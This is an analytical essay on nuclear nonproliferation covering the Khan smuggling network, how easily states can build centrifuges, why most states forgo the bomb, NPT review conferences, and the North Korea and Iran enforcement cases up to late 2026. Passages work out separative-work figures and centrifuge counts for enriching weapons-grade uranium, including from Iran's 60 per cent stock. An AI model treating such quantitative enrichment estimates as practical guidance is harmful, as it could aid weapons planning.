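A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges in the early 1970s while working in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He took designs and the names of component makers home to Pakistan, whose enrichment programme then bought much of what it needed from European firms. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold the technology to other countries. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its path from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

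Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts, and North Korea obtained sample centrifuges. Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant and ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. It also received uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and drawings of a warhead.

American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network for some years before they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port in October 2003. It was carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya via Dubai. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme, and much of its equipment went to the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

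The supplier groups had failed to stop the shipment because its route ran through Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which was a member. The network also divided the work among workshops and traders in several countries, so that each made or shipped parts with plausible industrial uses. The Malaysian company said it had not known what its parts were for. Middlemen can evade export licensing by lying about the customer or by placing the order in a country without controls.

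Private suppliers had already been a weak point in Iraq's case. In 1987 Iraq bought part of H+H Metalform, a German company that made machines for shaping thin-walled metal tubes. According to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study of illicit procurement, the company then supplied Iraq's missile and centrifuge programmes with equipment, components and on-site experts. As a part-owner, Iraq did not need to deceive the company to get this help.

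Governments responded to the Khan affair within months. In April 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state, including those outside the supplier groups, to set up effective export controls. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group also adopted a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments block unlisted goods that the buyer may intend for a nuclear weapons programme. These measures could not recover what the network had already sold. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, is a copy of the Pakistani machine. According to *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, from Iran Watch, Iran was running 36 IR-1 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) at its main plant at Natanz in May 2025, alongside 46 cascades of more powerful models.

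### The simple centrifuge

Khan's customers paid heavily for centrifuges, but R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks many countries could build their own. Australia began its own programme with a handful of researchers. Secrecy failed early. In 1960 American officials tried to persuade European allies to keep centrifuge research secret and control exports, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. That July, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped develop centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, described a working design in an unclassified report for the University of Virginia. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he had obtained a copy.

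Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and declassified American and British assessments. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The precision tools that were rare in the 1950s were ordinary workshop equipment by the 1980s. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as 20 million dollars. Such a plant is also very hard to detect.

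The record solidly supports Kemp. Thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a review of Kemp's article by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Jenkins stresses that Kemp would keep export controls, which force a state to develop the technology itself, spend time fixing its faults and settle for less powerful machines.

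Controls on advanced centrifuge designs and materials cannot stop a state from making highly enriched uranium, but they can make a secret plant much larger and therefore harder to staff, supply and hide. Making one significant quantity at 90 per cent enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of separative work. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* puts Urenco's early centrifuges at one unit a year or less and its best at close to 100. To produce that quantity in a year, a state would need at least 5,400 of the early machines or about 55 of the best. If it started from ordinary reactor fuel, about 1,200 of the early machines would be enough.

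### Why programmes stall

Hymans found that weapons projects have become slower and less successful, the opposite of what one would expect if centrifuges have become so easy to build. All seven dedicated projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about seventeen years. If success were unrelated to the starting date, the probability that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be less than 1 in 150, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

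Hymans doubts that export controls and inspections explain the slowdown, because both were weak until the early 1990s and projects were already stalling by then. Poverty does not explain it either, since the countries that failed were richer on average when they started ($5,520 per person, against $3,773 for those that succeeded, in 1990 dollars). He attributes the slowdown to poor management. Building a bomb requires thousands of technical decisions, and scientists make them well when political leaders leave them alone. In many later projects, leaders who faced few institutional limits interfered constantly, promoted loyalists and set specialists against one another.

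He tests the idea on China, because Mao's government was known for interfering with experts. General Nie Rongzhen shielded the bomb project from politics, and China tested a weapon in 1964, nine years after starting. Iraq, by contrast, spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has similarly argued that foreign assistance can hold a nuclear programme back. Buying machines does not provide the practical skill needed to run them, and a weak organisation may never acquire it. Libya fits this argument well, since it owned crates of centrifuge parts but never got a plant to work.

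Hymans's figures cannot separate the effects of bad management from those of outside pressure, though. War cut short Iraq's project in 1991, and Libya gave up its own under American and British pressure. His argument that slow projects tend to stay slow has also held up poorly in Iran's case. He described Iran's progress as extremely slow in 2013, but by 2025 the country had the 82 cascades at Natanz. It still had no bomb, but learning to enrich uranium was no longer the main obstacle.

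Kemp accepts much of this. In *3 Questions*, he told MIT News that running a research programme is still the hard part, that Libya and possibly Iraq failed at it, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. The evidence suggests that export controls most hinder badly run programmes, which have trouble replacing parts they cannot buy. They are much less of an obstacle to a country like Sweden or Japan, which could build what it needed and has chosen not to make weapons.

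### What delay is worth

Supply controls delay a weapons programme, raise its cost and give warning of it. The warning may be the most valuable effect. A state that has to buy restricted goods leaves orders, payments and shipments for intelligence agencies to find, as Libya did, while one that builds simple centrifuges at home leaves far fewer traces. Nobody has measured how much delay the controls cause on their own, because every slow programme also had other troubles. Allison and Herzog warn that the delay may shrink if 3D printing and AI supply the parts and expertise that states now have to buy.

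Other governments have to use the time to change what the state wants. Kemp advises reducing the threats that make governments seek nuclear weapons, and making their acquisition a source of disgrace instead of status. Intercepting the *BBC China* helped because Libya was already negotiating an end to its isolation, and American and British officials had something to offer it. North Korea bought from the same network, but in 2006, despite offers and threats, it tested a bomb made with plutonium from its own reactor.

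## Why most states chose not to build the bomb

According to Gibbons and Herzog's *Durable institution under fire?*, more than 30 states have at some point explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Export controls and inspections explain part of the difference, but not why countries as capable as Sweden and Japan decided against a bomb. Those decisions depended on protection by an ally, fear of sanctions, confidence that rivals were not building one either, and domestic politics. Usually several of these factors contributed, so it is hard to attribute a decision to any one of them.

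### Protection with a threat attached

A government with a nuclear-armed ally has less need for its own bomb. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but took six years to ratify it, partly because hawks in the ruling party wanted Japan to remain free to build a bomb while nuclear-armed China stayed outside the treaty. Before parliament debated ratification, the Ford administration reaffirmed that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack, which reduced opposition to the treaty.

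The United States had to pressure South Korea as well as reassure it. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme and negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, after the United States threatened to cancel economic and nuclear contracts if it didn't. American officials kept pressing because they feared that a South Korean bomb would lead North Korea and Japan to want their own. Park gave up the French plant in early 1976.

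Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, similarly argues from the case of West Germany between 1954 and 1969 that a security guarantee may not be enough unless the protector also threatens to abandon an ally that tries to build the bomb. The threat is awkward because abandonment would give the ally more reason to build one. It works while the ally believes that the protector will stay if the ally forgoes the bomb and might leave otherwise.

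The American security guarantee may also get too much credit. In *Article Review Forum 68* by Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), a set of reviews of proliferation research, the historian Hal Brands wonders how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the guarantee and how much from the American troops stationed there.

### Sanctions that rarely had to be used

In 1976 the IAEA found discrepancies in Taiwan's plutonium declarations, and Taiwan tried for a second time to obtain reprocessing technology. The American ambassador threatened to cut off nuclear, military and economic assistance. Taiwan had no other protector and gave up the attempt.

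In the mid-1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside full safeguards, which made the threat of sanctions believable. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that governments dependent on American trade and protection then mostly avoided starting weapons programmes, so Washington seldom had to punish them. The governments that went ahead, such as North Korea's, had little to lose, and sanctions on them mostly failed. On this view, judging the policy by the sanctions imposed makes it look much worse than it is, because they were imposed only where the threat had already failed.

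The argument is persuasive but hard to prove, because a programme that a government never started leaves no record. Many of the states most dependent on American trade were also under American protection, so it is difficult to separate the effect of feared sanctions from the effect of the alliance.

In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) uses data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012 and finds that offers of lasting peacetime commitments were the most effective way to get a state to reverse course. Coercion sometimes worked, but it often raised the risk that the state would go further. These states were already seeking weapons, and Miller would also expect coercion to do badly among them. If both are right, threats are most useful before a programme begins and offers afterwards.

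### Knowing that rivals abstain

A state may prefer a region without nuclear weapons and still build the bomb because it expects its rival to. Suppose a state assigns a value of 3 to neither side having the bomb, 2 to being the only one with it, 1 to both having it, and 0 to only the rival having it. Let p be the probability that the rival abstains.

Value of abstaining = 3p

Value of building = 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

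With these illustrative numbers, abstaining is better when p is above one half. Inspections and a binding treaty can therefore change a government's decision by raising its estimate of p, without changing what it wants.

West Germany was the state that others most wanted to keep from getting the bomb. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but it could still have gained a share in them through NATO. The United States later promoted a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, describes how the Soviet Union opposed any step that might bring West Germany closer to the bomb. The two superpowers settled the matter between 1964 and 1966, when the United States dropped its plan for the fleet but kept its bombs in allied countries.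 West Germany signed the NPT in 1969.

If Gerzhoy is right that American pressure kept West Germany from building the bomb, then coercing West Germany gave other states the assurance that persuaded them not to build it either. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in South Korea, where stopping Park's nuclear weapons program gave Japan one less reason to reconsider its own decision against the bomb.

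### Politics at home

Sweden was neutral, so no ally could openly offer it protection or threaten to withdraw it. Its military began nuclear weapons research soon after the Second World War, and in 1954 the supreme commander publicly called for a Swedish bomb. The governing Social Democrats split over the idea, with the party's women's federation leading the opposition. Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept the party together by postponing the decision while research continued. During the delay, public support fell and the money went to conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Swedish leaders may also have quietly counted on American help in a war, in which case expected protection would partly explain their decision.

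South Africa built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them after F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and set about ending apartheid and the country's isolation. It joined the NPT in 1991. Cuban troops withdrew from Angola in the same years, which removed South Africa's main outside threat, so the change of government does not fully explain the disarmament.

Joining the treaty can change a state's domestic politics. The CSIS analysis describes an argument that membership strengthens groups with a stake in compliance, such as nuclear power plant operators, who do not want a weapons programme to disrupt their business. States also joined because they hoped for nuclear trade. Indonesia showed little interest in the NPT for most of the 1970s, but in August 1978 its technology minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament that ratification was now necessary because it would open talks on nuclear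 cooperation.

### Collusion between the superpowers

The NPT is popularly explained in two contradictory ways, as a grand bargain that most states entered because it served them and as a cartel through which the nuclear powers protect their monopoly. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both.

In their account, most states would rather abstain than live in a world full of nuclear powers, but a few want the bomb regardless. In the illustration above, such a state would value being the only side with the bomb at 4 instead of 2. Building is then worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which beats abstaining by 1 whatever the rival does, so better information about the rival won't change the state's decision. Only an expected penalty greater than 1 will stop it from building.

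Imposing the penalty is expensive and loses the superpowers goodwill, so they can coerce a few states but not dozens. They need most states to comply willingly. Those states need the superpowers to stop the others, because if a few determined states armed themselves, their neighbours' estimates of p would fall and some would arm too.

The superpowers also have to act together. If Washington punishes a state and Moscow offers it aid, the penalty shrinks, and Moscow may gain a client. Gibbons and Herzog note that the Soviet Union did not interfere when the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, and did not offer either one an alternative. Moscow also pushed Egypt to sign the NPT in 1968 and North Korea to join in 1985, and it put some pressure on its ally Romania, which it suspected of nuclear ambitions.

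By colluding to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, both superpowers kept their military lead and their influence over allies, and lowered the risk that a weaker state would draw them into a nuclear war. Coe and Vaynman trace this collusion to the trouble that newly nuclear allies had caused. France had become a difficult member of NATO, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti is unconvinced by this explanation of why the superpowers colluded, though his objection doesn't challenge the claim that they did. He argues in *Article Review Forum 68* that the Soviet leaders' main worry was always Germany, and that Washington changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach the United States, which made sharing weapons with allies far more dangerous. The record of the Multilateral Force supports him on Germany. The motive affects how long we should expect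 cooperation to last. Russia and the United States can still destroy each other, so cooperation based on that fear could survive a long period of hostility.

In Coe and Vaynman's less reassuring account, when great powers become rivals, each has less reason to punish a state that the other might court, and a government that wants the bomb can look for the more lenient patron. Gibbons and Herzog see early signs of this. Russia and China have agreed to provide nuclear assistance to states that have no Additional Protocol, including Egypt, and neither championed a 2010 American proposal to make withdrawal from the NPT harder. A Quincy Institute brief from January 2026, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the whole nonproliferation system.

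The treaty has lasted through one change in the balance of power. CSIS points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, when there were no longer two superpowers to collude. Gibbons and Herzog reply that American dominance brought them in instead. That seems right for the 1990s, but it means the treaty has not yet been through a long rivalry among three powers. So far Russia and China have been lax about inspections but have shown no wish for more nuclear-armed states.

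### What the other states obtained

The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington research institute, gives more weight to the states without nuclear weapons. Nobody could force them all to give up the right to build a bomb, so the rules had to satisfy their core interests.

The drafting history gives this view some support. The identical drafts that the two superpowers presented in August 1967 would have made the treaty permanent and had no article on disarmament. The final text included a disarmament article, Article VI, and set an initial term of 25 years. The treaty became permanent only in 1995, when, according to *A subtle call to greatness*, the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to secure the change.

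But the superpowers gave up little that mattered to them. They drafted much of the text in private and regularly rejected proposals from non-aligned countries. A Brazilian diplomat who took part said that in his view "there were no negotiations" at the Geneva conference. Gibbons (2021) describes Article VI as a "watered down" response to calls for a real commitment to disarm. The non-nuclear states' most useful gain was probably the expiry date, which they lost when the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995.

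### The disarmament promise

In 2000, the nuclear-weapon states went further and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. In a March 2026 paper, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes Germany, Japan and Mexico, insisted that such commitments remain valid and called progress inadequate.

How inadequate disarmament has been depends on the starting point. According to SIPRI, the United States and Russia have cut their combined holdings by 82 per cent since the end of the Cold War, to 10,462 warheads. That is a substantial achievement, but the two countries still own 86 per cent of the world's 12,187 warheads, and military stockpiles are growing again.

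New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the two countries have no agreed limits on their arsenals for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating any. Russia proposed that both sides keep to the old limits for another year. The United States wants talks that include China. China, whose stockpile is about an eighth the size of the American one, calls this an attempt to shift responsibility onto others.

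By 2017, many non-nuclear states had stopped waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. That year, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession outright and took effect in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has, and neither has any NATO member. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise nuclear weapons as earlier bans stigmatised landmines. Critics fear it will draw effort away from the NPT without eliminating any warheads. The new treaty's members have so far stayed in the NPT, which suggests that they still value it and are protesting against how the nuclear powers have behaved.

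### Three conferences without an agreement

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and adopt a final document only by consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

The 2026 conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May, deadlocked over a single paragraph, which expressed concern about breaches of safeguards agreements and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.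 The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so neither government had to block it formally.

The dispute over Iran may have hidden a wider lack of enthusiasm for the draft. Elbahtimy, who followed the final day in New York, reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that other disagreements could also have blocked it, and that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether it passed. The draft's disarmament section had shrunk steadily. According to the United Nations account, references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first had been removed or weakened by the end, as had criticism of states that are expanding their arsenals.

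Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments, even while they accused one another of arms racing and secret testing. They still act as a cartel when their own weapons are at stake. But most other states insisted on keeping support for the ban on nuclear tests, and the American attempt to delete it failed.

Opinions differ on whether a failed conference means the treaty is failing. Viet called a third failed conference "disastrous", and Elbahtimy rejects the argument that the treaty can do without agreed documents. He writes that treaties draw their strength from political authority and their members' continued investment. The counterargument is that the legal obligations remain in force, nearly all states still comply, and no state has left since North Korea.

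The record supports the reply, at least on the narrow question of whether members stay. The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed to agree on a final document, but South Africa, China and France all joined within two years of the 1990 failure. People have also predicted the treaty's collapse before. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Collisions* found years ago that observers widely saw the NPT as a system in distress, and no new nuclear-armed state has appeared since.

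Deadlock prevents members from repairing the treaty. Closing the gap in Article X, or making the Additional Protocol compulsory, would need broad agreement that the conferences no longer produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) also argues that nearly 200 states will stay motivated only if the few with weapons show over time that they are willing to give them up. If so, deadlock could erode that motivation for years before any government acts on it.

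### Allies that are hedging

Debates in countries that have or seek American protection may give an earlier warning than the conferences. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. The United States responded much as it had to Japan in the 1970s. That April it offered South Korea a larger say in nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT.

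In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the United States backed a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, though it had made Park give up reprocessing half a century earlier. It also approved South Korea's plans for nuclear-powered submarines.

Poland's debate is mostly about gaining protection from its allies' nuclear weapons. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones, and showed interest in France's offers to discuss extending its deterrent to allies. President Andrzej Duda asked the United States that month to station nuclear weapons on Polish soil. A Polish bomb is a distant prospect because the country has neither an enrichment plant nor a working power reactor.

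Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said publicly in 2018, and again in September 2023, that Saudi Arabia would get a nuclear bomb if its rival Iran did. The country had joined the NPT in 1988 under American pressure, after buying Chinese missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads. In January 2025 its energy minister announced plans to enrich uranium and sell it, and that November the United States and Saudi Arabia said they had completed negotiations on civilian nuclear cooperation.

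None of these plans breaks the treaty, but each plant would add to its owner's latency. The United States is less able to refuse than it was in 1976, when Taiwan had no one else to turn to. If Washington refused today, the Saudi government could order from Moscow or Beijing.

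## What happens when a state breaks the rules or leaves

The NPT has no clause on punishment. A state that cheats faces whatever penalty other governments can agree on, and they have to agree at both the IAEA and the UN. North Korea and Iran have both been through this procedure. In each case, inspectors documented a problem long before governments agreed on a response, and the response was inadequate.

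### From a finding to a penalty

Inspectors give their evidence to the IAEA's director general, who reports it to the Board of Governors. A majority of the board can find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board can then cut off technical aid. It can also recommend that the General Conference, where all IAEA member states vote, suspend the state's privileges, which takes a two-thirds majority. Both penalties are mild, so a finding matters mainly because it can bring the case before the UN Security Council. The council can order sanctions that bind every country, and can authorise force. Either step needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

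The procedure can stall at every stage. Inspectors cannot document a breach in a building they cannot enter. Board members may prefer to keep negotiating, and a finding of non-compliance does not automatically go to the UN Security Council. The board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, but reporting it to the council took a separate resolution fifteen months later, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains. Once a case reaches the council, a permanent member can block action against an ally. The board reported Syria in 2011 over a secret reactor, and the council never acted.

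Each government is responsible for enforcing sanctions at its own ports and among its own companies, while a committee of council members and a panel of independent experts watch for violations. The panel's mandate lapses unless the council renews it. Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024, ending 14 years of monitoring, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

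A state can avoid some of this by leaving. Under the standard agreement, safeguards last only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and the treaty does not require a departing member to return the reactors or uranium it acquired as a member. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before withdrawing, and it encouraged suppliers to write contracts that let them reclaim their goods, though recovering a reactor from an unwilling government would be hard. The main protection in Article X is therefore the three months' notice, which gives other governments time to bargain or threaten.

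### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992, years after the deadline. It declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, but the IAEA's samples soon contradicted its account of how it had made the plutonium. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from earlier plutonium production. The agency showed its board American satellite photographs of the sites. North Korea refused the inspections, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

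The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, so the system had worked quickly up to this point. In May the council passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider. China abstained and opposed sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the notice period ended.

In the spring of 1994, North Korean engineers unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors select samples, which destroyed the best evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with the outline of a deal.

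Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and stayed in the NPT. The United States promised to arrange the construction of two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running. North Korea did not have to clear up the plutonium discrepancy until much of the first reactor was finished.

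The freeze on plutonium production held for eight years, but during that time North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from the Khan network. In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, which it later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 of the 90 days' notice in 1993. NPT members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid, so the UN still counts North Korea as a party.

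The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the council again in February 2003, and the council again imposed no sanctions. China hosted talks among six countries instead. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the council unanimously adopted its first broad sanctions on the country, more than thirteen years after the board's first report.

Within months of their first visit to North Korea, inspectors used a few samples and some photographs to show that its declaration about plutonium was false. Detection worked less well for enrichment. Outsiders had seen signs of foreign purchases, but no inspector saw a centrifuge plant before North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists in 2010.

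The response failed because the governments with the most influence feared other outcomes more than a North Korean bomb. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and the United States did not want a war with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery. Critics of the Agreed Framework say it rewarded North Korea for cheating and let it continue cheating with centrifuges. Its defenders point out that most of the plutonium North Korea had by 2006 came from the fuel rods that the freeze had kept under seal, or from the reactor after it restarted. The timing supports the defenders, although a longer freeze would still have left the enrichment programme to deal with.

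### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran's case began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed that the country was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had hidden experiments with nuclear material for almost two decades. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated, but the suspension did not last.

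The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the council completed the procedure. It first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions when Iran did not comply (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for the sanctions. Iran kept enriching uranium, but it also came to need relief from the sanctions, which gave the other governments something to bargain with.

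In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran accepted limits far tighter than the NPT's. It agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it, and that for ten years it would run only about 5,000 basic centrifuges. It also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. American officials estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Critics objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal left out missiles, and that it accepted enrichment on Iranian soil.

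The negotiators also made sure that no veto could block the return of the old UN sanctions on Iran. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed them. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. No power reactor needs uranium enriched that far, so the American exit does not fully explain Iran's decision. But the exit weakened the bargain that the sanctions had produced, because Iran had accepted the limits and still faced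 American sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Russia and China reject the move as invalid and argue that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the resolution behind the deal expired. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a one-year extension for the expert panel on Iran, in a vote of 11 to two with two abstentions. The National reports that the sanctions committee cannot do any work because it has no chair. The negotiators had found a way to restore the sanctions without Russian and Chinese consent, but they had no way to make the two governments help apply them.

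### The strikes and the missing uranium

The board's June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the finding. According to the IAEA's chronology, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June and included American strikes on three facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing started and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

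Two attempts to restart inspections failed. In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister met in Cairo and agreed on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. In June, after Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead, but inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites.

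On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. AP's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Escalates Iran Crisis, Refers Tehran to UN Security Council* (2026) also reports 23 votes in favour. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action, according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

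So far he has been right. When Grossi briefed the council on 27 October, members had to vote on whether to adopt the agenda, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports. Russia and China voted against it and lost because they cannot veto procedural decisions, but they could veto any new sanctions.

Grossi reported on 13 November that inspectors can no longer verify the state or location of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of another 8,599.6 kg at lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Without that information, the agency "is not able to conclude" that Iran has diverted none of the uranium, but this is not an accusation that Iran is making a weapon.

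The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Very little enrichment work remains. Making one significant quantity at 90 per cent from this stock takes about 62 units of separative work if the waste is left at 20 per cent, against the 5,400 or so needed from natural uranium:

Work per kg of product = V(0.9) + 0.75 × V(0.2) − 1.75 × V(0.6) ≈ 2.24 units

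Work for one significant quantity = 27.8 kg × 2.24 ≈ 62 units

About 750 basic centrifuges, each doing one unit a year, could finish that in a month. Iran would still have to turn the product into metal and build a device around it. But a plant of that size would have less than a sixth of the centrifuges the 2015 deal allowed at Natanz, and would be much easier to hide.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day, and inspectors have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting that it does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*,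 the agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, and Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had stayed near the Isfahan plant.

### Iran's reasons for staying in, so far

Iranian politicians have been pushing harder for withdrawal. Lawmakers submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board in September 2026. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the government to consider leaving, according to Press TV's *Iran's Assembly of Experts* (2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leadership decided. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы* reports that Iran's foreign ministry confirms the debate but says the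 country remains a party to the treaty.

Iran would gain little by leaving the treaty now. It already keeps inspectors away from every declared site except the Bushehr power plant, which they visited twice in the three months before the November report. Giving formal notice would also annoy Russia, which has said it does not want Iran to leave and whose vetoes Iran needs. It would also start a three-month notice period, and Israel or the United States might treat the end of that period as a deadline for another attack.

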